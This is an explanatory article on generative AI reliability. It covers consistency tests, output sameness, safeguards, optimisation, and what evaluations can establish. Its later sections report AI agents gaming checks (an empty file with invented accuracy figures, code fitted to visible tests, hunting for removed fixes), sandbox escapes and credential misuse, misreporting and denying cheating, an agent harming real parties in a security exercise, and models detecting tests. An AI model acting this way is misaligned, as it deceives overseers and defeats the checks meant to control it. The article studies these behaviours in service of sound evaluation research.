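In OpenAI's results for a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. It got each of the other questions wrong at least once, so its accuracy across all attempts could have been anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%. A company that tried each question once could have seen a score near 90% even though the model was unreliable on more than a third of them.

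Choosing the most probable token at every step removes most of this variation, but it doesn't help when two people word the same question differently. An unusual wording can also cause an error by itself. For example, Kalai and colleagues say that some models may err when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is rare in their training data.

If a model invents a date, it will often invent a different one when asked again, so researchers have built detectors that prompt the model with related questions and check the answers for contradictions. These detectors are less useful for catching popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time.

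### Similar answers from different models

The same systems also produce answers that are too much alike. This happens when one or two very typical answers attract most of the probability, as with a request for a metaphor. A model that hasn't learned someone's birthday instead spreads its probability over many dates.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers to open-ended requests are. They collected 26,070 such requests that people had sent to a chatbot, picked 100, and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 means identical. For answers from the same model to the same request, average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models,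 average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Those numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offered this only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original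 study.

Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs did, two to three times as many. So there is some excess similarity, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. But when Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in the answers from those 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 other models, 80.5% used a river. "Time" was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

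Neither study shows whether people would do better, and the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped the answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Users can get more variety by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and more of the answers were hard to classify.

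Similar outputs matter most when many people ask a system for ideas. About 15% of the open-ended requests in the original study involved brainstorming. A student loses nothing by comparing time to a river, but it is a problem if thirty students in a class do so, and their teacher can notice it only by comparing the essays.

### Harmful content made on request

A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what it was asked to do. If someone asks for a working cyberattack, a fabricated or muddled answer is safer than a correct one, so improving a model's accuracy can make this problem worse.

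Often, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether an output is harmful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks requests to write code that exploits software flaws, along with most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Organisations that pass a verification process can use Mythos, which allows more of this work. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser so that it can fix them, but an attacker would want the same list of flaws.

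Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably legitimate.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also improved in conversations where the danger came from the context and no single message was plainly harmful. But later models can lose such gains. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found that early versions of GPT-6.2 were worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and adjusted what the models refuse. People can also disagree about how to score refusals. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that some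 of Fable 5.2's scores for avoiding harm fell, but suspects that the model was often right and the scoring guide wrong.

### Uses the developer never planned for

Engineers define reliability as the ability to perform required functions under stated conditions for a specified time. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, apply this definition to several kinds of AI. For a conventional system, the required function is something like an accurate prediction, but for a generative system they describe it as producing output that is trustworthy, safe and suited to the context. This is hard to test for a general chatbot because its developer mostly doesn't know the context in which it will be used.

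Jiang and colleagues tried to list the kinds of open-ended request people make. They wrote 17 categories by studying examples, then had GPT-4o sort the full collection, and it proposed 314 further types.

Some unplanned uses conflict with the developer's aims. Researchers now use chatbots in place of people, to answer surveys or to play the customer when testing another chatbot. Developers usually train an assistant to have one consistent voice, but a survey needs the variety of a whole population.

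In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on seven open models, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to write the next human message at about 4,200 points in recorded conversations. The assistants gave much higher probabilities to their own messages than to the ones people had actually written, whereas the original predictors gave the two similar probabilities. Kang and colleagues warn that a repetitive simulated user "may appear reasonable under isolated inspection". The models had only 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest models. The assistants were doing what their training had rewarded, and a developer who tested them only as assistants would have found nothing wrong.

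### What it takes to see each failure

In most of these cases, a single output can look sound. People need different evidence to find each problem, and a good result on one measure is weak evidence of how a system does on the others.

| Failure | What reveals it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | One output and a reliable record | Fluent text, or the same wrong answer every time |
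| Inconsistency | Several answers to the same question | A test that tries each question once |
| Sameness | Many answers, and human answers to compare them with | Each answer being good by itself |
| Harmful content | One output, and knowledge of who wants it and why | High accuracy, which makes it more dangerous |
| Unplanned use | Knowledge of what the user does with the output | Good results on the tasks the developer tested |
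| Biased risk score | Thousands of scores, and what later happened to the people | Good average accuracy |

The last row, included for comparison, shows that the two kinds of system can fail in similar ways, since sameness, like the bias in the hospital score, appears only in the aggregate. They differ more clearly in how their errors are distributed. The hospital score's bias ran in one direction and had one cause, so changing the target could reduce it for everyone at once. Fabrications are scattered, so correcting one invented birthday does not prevent the next, and a hospital can use a fabrication rate to estimate how many summaries contain errors but not to identify which ones. Finding no errors in a test also gives little assurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of the company's tests for unwanted behaviour that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability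 across settings".

Some outputs fail without containing anything false. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so a report could mislead its reader even if every sentence were true. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant. The papers existed, so only someone who knew the field could tell that they didn't support the point, whereas a clerk can discover that a court case doesn't exist by looking it up.

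## Generative models trained or used to maximise a score

A company that runs only chatbots might think it has nothing to learn from a boat that circles in a lagoon to collect points. The argument would go like this:

1. Generative models only imitate text.
2. Systems that imitate don't pursue objectives.
3. So the failures of optimisers don't concern them.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The hospital cost score doesn't pursue a goal when it runs, yet it failed because its developers trained it on a poor proxy. Any system trained on a measure can reproduce the measure's faults. The premises are still worth checking, because the first was roughly true of the language models of 2020 and people still disagree about the second.

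### From human ratings to automatic checks

Next-word prediction produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever style the prompt suggests. As Srivastava and Aggarwal describe, developers usually turn it into an assistant in three stages. They first fine-tune it on good example answers, which is still imitation. Next, they ask people to choose the better answer in each of many pairs and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

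A typical reward model gives each answer a score r and estimates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of one point means that about 73% of people should prefer A, and a lead of three points means about 95%. The formula doesn't include their reasons, so an answer can lead because it is correct or because it sounds confident.

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some developers use another model as the rater, or have the model criticise and revise its own answers using a list of principles. For mathematics and code, the reward can often come instead from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against a set of tests.

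One common method samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each one's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failing one gets about −0.6. Training makes every token in the two passing attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are identical, so the attempts provide no training signal.

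Any program that passes the tests gets a reward of 1, whether it solves the problem or just returns the answers the tests expect.

The first premise is therefore true of base models, but most people use models that have been through these later stages. Finding out how much these stages change a model requires experiments.

### Less randomness and more flattery

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 with four further-trained versions. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model's answers were fairly evenly spread. The other versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own assistant version chose it most of the time. 7 was also the base model's most common answer, and people asked for a random number tend to say it too, so the later training seems to have exaggerated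 a bias learned from human text.

Each version of the model was also asked for lists of ten random numbers. A truly random list from this range usually contains about three repeats, and only about one list in 650 contains none. The base model most often produced three repeats, while every other version most often produced none.

Being predictable makes a player lose more often in some games. West and Potts had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the likeliest spot. Hiding at random would win about 86% of rounds. The larger, 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%. A version fine-tuned only on example answers won 53.1%, and one that also had preference training and reinforcement learning won 33.2%. Training to imitate selected examples accounted for about half of this drop, so rewards aren't the only cause.

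For poetry, they ran small contests on four topics, judged by people. The base model won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. People's preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so a reward model trained on such preferences would favour pleasant poems. The result is only suggestive, because the contests used five poems per model on each topic and all the models came from one family, but it is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that chatbots give similar answers.

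Training a model on users' approval can also make it flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. The company believed that one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding a model for these ratings is much the same mistake as ranking a social media feed by engagement.

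Kang and colleagues go further and describe flattery as an expected result of the training that follows pretraining, and as absent from base models. They didn't test this, however, and a base model could have learned some flattery by imitation, because people often flatter each other in writing.

### Reward hacking in coding tasks

Coding agents provide better evidence, because researchers can read a log of everything the agent did. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or training a small prediction model. Each task had an honest solution, but it also allowed shortcuts of a kind common in real tests. In one run, an agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking program and saw that it looked only for a file and some numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up the numbers.

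Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate of shortcuts, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but learned mainly from example answers in its later training, had a rate of 0.6%. Both models learned from the same original training text, so imitation of that text can't explain the gap. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training differed in more than the use of rewards. The Claude models' broader training also included reinforcement learning, so rewards don't inevitably lead to high rates of shortcuts.

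Thaman then made the honest solutions harder while leaving the same shortcuts open, and all 13 models hacked more often. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. Closing the shortcuts in the standard tasks cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%).

*Countdown-Code* (2026) examined whether small models that had learned to cheat in a simple environment would also cheat on realistic programming problems, by writing code to fit the few tests they could see. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that had no honest solution, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the results. Anthropic has also tested whether models will leave a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, when most of the tasks can't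 be solved inside it.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Shortcuts where an honest solution existed | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| *Countdown-Code* | Code written to fit the visible tests | Up to 41%, after training on checked rewards |
| *Reward Hacking* | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6; 37.5% for Mythos Preview |
| Help Net Security | Use of files or credentials from outside the sandbox | 39% for Claude Mythos 5; 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |

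These rates depend as much on the tests as on the models. An agent given an impossible task can only cheat or fail, so a 37.5% cheating rate on such tasks may reflect a weaker tendency to cheat than a 13.9% rate on tasks with an honest solution. The 41% figure excludes programs that failed the visible tests, because a model that can't pass any test would otherwise look honest.

Telling a model not to cheat has an uneven effect. On the impossible coding tasks, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate to 20.0% and Opus 4.6's to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

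Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Models solve these tasks on some attempts and fail on others. Gui removed the real fixes from the agents' copies of the code and cut off their internet access. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Such searches were rare on easier problems. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments whose builders had accidentally left the answers inside. That is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. Human programmers who are stuck on a bug also look for someone else's fix, so models could have learned some of this behaviour by imitating them.

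Hacking rates seem to be falling on fixed tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking in Anthropic's more recent reasoning models, but noted that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks than the benchmark contains. Sandbox escapes fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, though Help Net Security also reports that the newer model more often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models become more capable.

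### Measuring whether a model pursues a goal

The second premise looks doubtful because the people being imitated were pursuing goals. Predicting a strong chess player's moves means predicting moves that tend to win, so good imitation of a person with a goal can look just like having the goal. It is harder to say how consistently a language model works towards a goal that a user gives it.

Success alone is a poor guide, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by using all its relevant abilities. Their measure is

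(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A score of 1 means the model performed as well as it could, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1.

Researchers tested eight models on simulated wooden blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers also gave each model a task that involved only measuring, to find out how well it could measure.

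A tower of two blocks picked at random is 15 cm tall on average. Suppose a model measures well enough on its own to reach 17 cm, but its towers average only 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

Most models scored below 1, usually because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of a model. Encouraging the models to "really go for it" helped only a little.

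These experiments used one toy environment and models from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. They also measured only how models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that took few measurements might have been trained to keep its answers short, and so have been pursuing a different objective rather than none.

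In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes drawn in text, and also looked inside the model. It made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. One would expect both results from a system that is working out a route to the exit.

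When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They guess that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt.

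Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the exit within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Many mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the exit.

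But the model's moves fitted the true maze slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% compared with 82.5%), so the reconstruction doesn't perfectly capture what the model was using. Changing the internal activity at any single layer also left the moves unchanged. The study therefore can't show that this internal map guides the model's behaviour, and it covers only one fairly small model.

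Agents in 2026 also had the opposite problem to the careless block-builders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a security exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. After reviewing four earlier incidents, Anthropic concluded that its models had kept working on the assigned task even when this could cause harm, and it found no sign of goals beyond that task. The second premise is therefore wrong about goals that users assign, but these incidents are not evidence that the models have goals of their own.

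### Generators inside a search loop

A generative model can also become part of an optimiser without any further training. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works in four steps:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
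4. The system keeps promising programs and uses them in later prompts.

This resembles best-of-n sampling, except that winners from one round become the starting point for the next. The search can therefore reach programs that the language model would almost never write in one attempt. It also optimises the score much harder than a single round of selection does.

The language model and the evaluator fail in different ways. The model may write code that doesn't run or calls a function that doesn't exist, but the evaluator discards such programs. The evaluator can't propose programs itself, so the search may stall if the model's proposals are all alike. Like any fixed objective, the evaluator's score may be a poor proxy for the intended goal, omit an aim or contain a loophole.

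How serious these problems are depends on the evaluator. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. Anyone can multiply out the formulas to confirm that they give the right answer for all numbers, so there is no gap between the score and the goal. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluator for that rule was a simulation based on past workloads, which might have differed from future ones, so Google could be confident in the rule only after using it and measuring the result, a saving of about 0.7% of its computing capacity.

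Loose scoring causes problems even in mathematics. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited approximations in their scoring code instead of finding a real solution.

A proof checker is much harder to exploit because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours. According to Business Today, this took 1,000 agents working from the existing proof. If an agent invents a false intermediate result, the checker will reject any attempt to prove it, however convincing the text is.

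Extra search does no harm here, unlike in the painkiller example. If a checker is sound, no false theorem can pass, so trying a million proofs only improves the chance of finding a correct one.

Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. For most software, people have only tests, which cover a limited number of inputs, so code can pass by handling only those inputs correctly.

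Checking the result also doesn't reveal what an agent did to get it. An agent could use a password without permission and still deliver a correct program. If someone asks for code to attack a computer, a reliable test of whether the attack works makes the system more dangerous.

### How much the imitative base still matters

Some researchers think that talk of goals and optimisation misdescribes language models. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, more like libraries or markets than intelligent agents. Everitt and colleagues mention this view in their study and suggest that developers could at least design models to be less agent-like where that is safer.

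Considerable evidence supports this view. The preference for 7 was already present in the base model. The useless key seems to have attracted the maze-solver because of what keys mean in human stories and games. The drift penalty in reward training is meant to keep a model close to where it started. Even R1-Zero took no detected shortcut in about 86% of cases. The shortcuts it did take, such as making up results to finish a job, are ones that people also take and write about.

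The DeepSeek comparison is the best evidence on the other side. Two models with the same base differed in their rate of hacking by a factor of about 23, so later training can greatly change how often a model does something, even if the base determines most of what it can do. That difference matters a lot to anyone whose agent runs thousands of tasks a day.

Today's agents seem to get fabrication and sameness from generative training, and flattery and reward hacking largely from optimisation. Later training can make sameness worse, though, and optimising for a score can also lead a model to fabricate. The agent that submitted an empty file had learned by imitation how to write believable accuracy figures, but it wrote them because the checker would accept them. There is much weaker evidence that models inherit the more dramatic failure, in which an optimiser pursues a goal that nobody gave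 it.

Suppose a hospital retrains its discharge-summary assistant on clinicians' ratings. Clinicians notice clumsy prose more easily than a missing allergy, so the assistant could learn to write summaries that they like better but that omit more information.

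## What testing can establish about each kind

Before a hospital starts using a sepsis score or a drafting assistant, it can test either one on a few hundred old cases to estimate how often it will be wrong, but the results support firmer conclusions about the score. Wang and colleagues, who divide AI into task-specific and general-purpose systems, say this is because tests of task-specific systems have a clear target and a bounded scope, and other people can reproduce them.

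### Target, scope and reproducibility

A test has a clear target if the system's purpose determines what to measure. Developers trained the sepsis score to predict sepsis, so testers can hold back some patients' records, run the score on them and count the errors. The assistant's original training objective, predicting text, gives testers no such target, so they have to choose one. They often choose a general ability, such as reasoning, and measure it with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between such abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous". For example, an assistant that passes a medical exam may still leave an allergy out of a summary.

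A test has a bounded scope if testers can define in advance the inputs and uses the test must cover. The sepsis score only receives a patient's record and returns a number from 0 to 100. A clinician can ask the assistant, but not the score, to calculate a dose or write to a patient's family.

A test is reproducible if different testers get the same result from the same inputs and the same measure. Two teams that run the sepsis score on the same records will get the same result if they agree on what counts as sepsis and whether to count patients or predictions. An assistant's results also depend on its standing instructions and any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues note that these can make one model behave very differently on what seems to be the same task, so a vendor's test results may not hold for the hospital's version.

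Reliability engineers have similar requirements for any machine. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence may no longer apply when someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. This is a particular problem for a hospital that rents a language model its vendor keeps updating.

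### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of cases, and a tester tries n cases picked at random from those it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that fails in 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a system passes all 300, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, this limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

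The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If reviewers notice half of them, 300 apparent passes show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%.

It also assumes that the cases in use resemble the test cases. Suppose 10% of the requests that clinicians make are of a kind the testers never tried. All of those could fail, so the limit on the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

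More trials of the original kind could never bring this below 10%.

A hospital can check for such a difference with the sepsis score because the inputs are a fixed list of fields. Staff can compare this month's patients with the test patients by age, diagnosis or how often a laboratory result is missing. If the proportion of cancer patients has doubled, they have good reason to test again, because the first version of Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. The link between the inputs and the disease can also change while the inputs look the same. The hospital can still recalculate the error rate, because it soon learns which patients developed sepsis, at least as clinicians recorded it. Lin and Zhang list data drift and silent failures of monitoring among the typical problems of conventional AI, so someone also has to check that the monitoring works.

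This is much harder to do for the assistant. Clinicians at Duke typed more than 46,000 different prompts into theirs. A hospital could sort logged requests by topic and notice, for example, that questions about drug doses had doubled. But it would not know whether the new questions were harder for the model, and usually no later event shows whether an answer was right.

One partial solution is to take the test cases from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having different models continue them from the same point. This makes the test resemble past use, though not necessarily future use. If the model is an agent, a second model has to simulate its tools' responses, which may differ from what the real tools would return.

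OpenAI also runs AI agents that look for situations where a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't measure how often the failure happens in normal use, because the agents keep changing the situation to provoke failures.

### Twenty steps in a row

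An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

This often-quoted calculation assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are in real tasks. An agent that gets 95% of steps right could finish anywhere from none of its tasks to 95% of them. If it misunderstands 5% of requests and gets every step of those tasks wrong, it still finishes the other 95%. If it makes exactly one mistake in every 20-step task, it finishes none. An agent can also correct its own mistakes. If it corrects 80% of them and the rest are still independent, its effective success rate is 99% per step and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks.

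Independence also matters for checking. If three reviewers each miss 5% of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in 8,000. Three copies of one model will probably do much worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often they all fail.

Testing complete tasks is therefore safer than working out a success rate from single steps, but someone then has to judge whether each task was done well.

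### Marking answers without an answer key

The most careful method is to have experts score each output against a rubric, a list of criteria. The Dutch clinicians who compared discharge summaries did roughly this, but their total scores were equal despite a difference in trust. Experts are also expensive, and they can miss omissions.

Asking people which of two answers they prefer is quicker, and they can often choose even when they can't say what a good answer would contain. But the votes don't record their reasons, so a tester who wanted original poems would have learned almost nothing from the votes in West and Potts's poetry contests. A preference is also only relative, so a model whose summary omits an allergy could still win every comparison because the other summaries were worse.

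A language model can do either job thousands of times at little cost. Model judges are known to favour longer answers, and the order in which they see two answers can affect which one they choose. Testers can swap the order to check for the second problem. They can also compare one judge with another, as in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots. Its researchers used a model to detect when the robots' models suspected a test, then repeated the work with revised instructions and with a judge from a different model family. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

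(actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

and got values from 0.85 to 0.92. If two judges each flag 19% of cases, they will agree on 69% by chance, and a kappa of 0.85 means that they actually agree on about 95%. That is high, but judges can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data.

Automatic checks mark the same result the same way every time, but the stored answer may be wrong. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service, and a 2025 review found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without the faulty tasks. Removing them significantly raised the agents' accuracy. It also made their confidence look better judged, because an agent that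 solves a task but is marked wrong appears overconfident.

Agents can also cheat on tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online or probed the evaluation software. When asked afterwards, they admitted doing wrong less than half the time. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, which AISI attributes to differences in training. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. Undetected cheating would make a model look more capable than it is.

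### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks completed in one attempt. Rabanser and colleagues argue that aviation and nuclear engineers would never accept this, and borrow four dimensions of reliability from those fields. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files.

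| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions each time but in a different order |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most agents coped with faulty tools, but many did worse when the wording changed |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were | Confidence now matches average accuracy better, but on GAIA it is no better at telling successes from failures |
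| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules in τ-bench and rate the harm | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Take two agents that are both right 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others, so p is 1 or 0 for every task and its consistency is 1. The other solves every task on three attempts out of five, so its consistency is (0.2)², or 0.04. A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails. It can't do that with the second, because any task may go wrong. A sepsis score that gives the same number whenever it receives the same record has a consistency of 1 automatically, including on the patients it gets wrong.

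The two findings about confidence can both be true. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check.

Across two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended ones allow more kinds of failure. This would support treating open-ended work differently, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

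Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make all these measures unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also consistent, but they say that agents are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. Someone using a model for brainstorming wants different ideas each time.

The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. The safety results depend on a model's judgement, with the problems that involves, and the agents were set up in only one way on each benchmark.

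### Models that suspect a test

The statistics above are valid only if a system behaves the same in tests as in use. That is safe to assume for the sepsis score, which processes a test record exactly like any other. A narrow system can be built to detect tests, as Volkswagen's engine software was, but someone has to program it to. Language models seem to have learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

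*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often the model mentions being tested unprompted, or ask it directly to distinguish tests from real use. The paper adds that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect that it isn't real.

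Generative models now often voice suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models, and Help Net Security reports that the company considers the high rates in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 an obstacle to predicting real-world behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model voiced suspicion so often.

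A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity for cases where awareness of a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), quotes the system card's finding that the evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice or action in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

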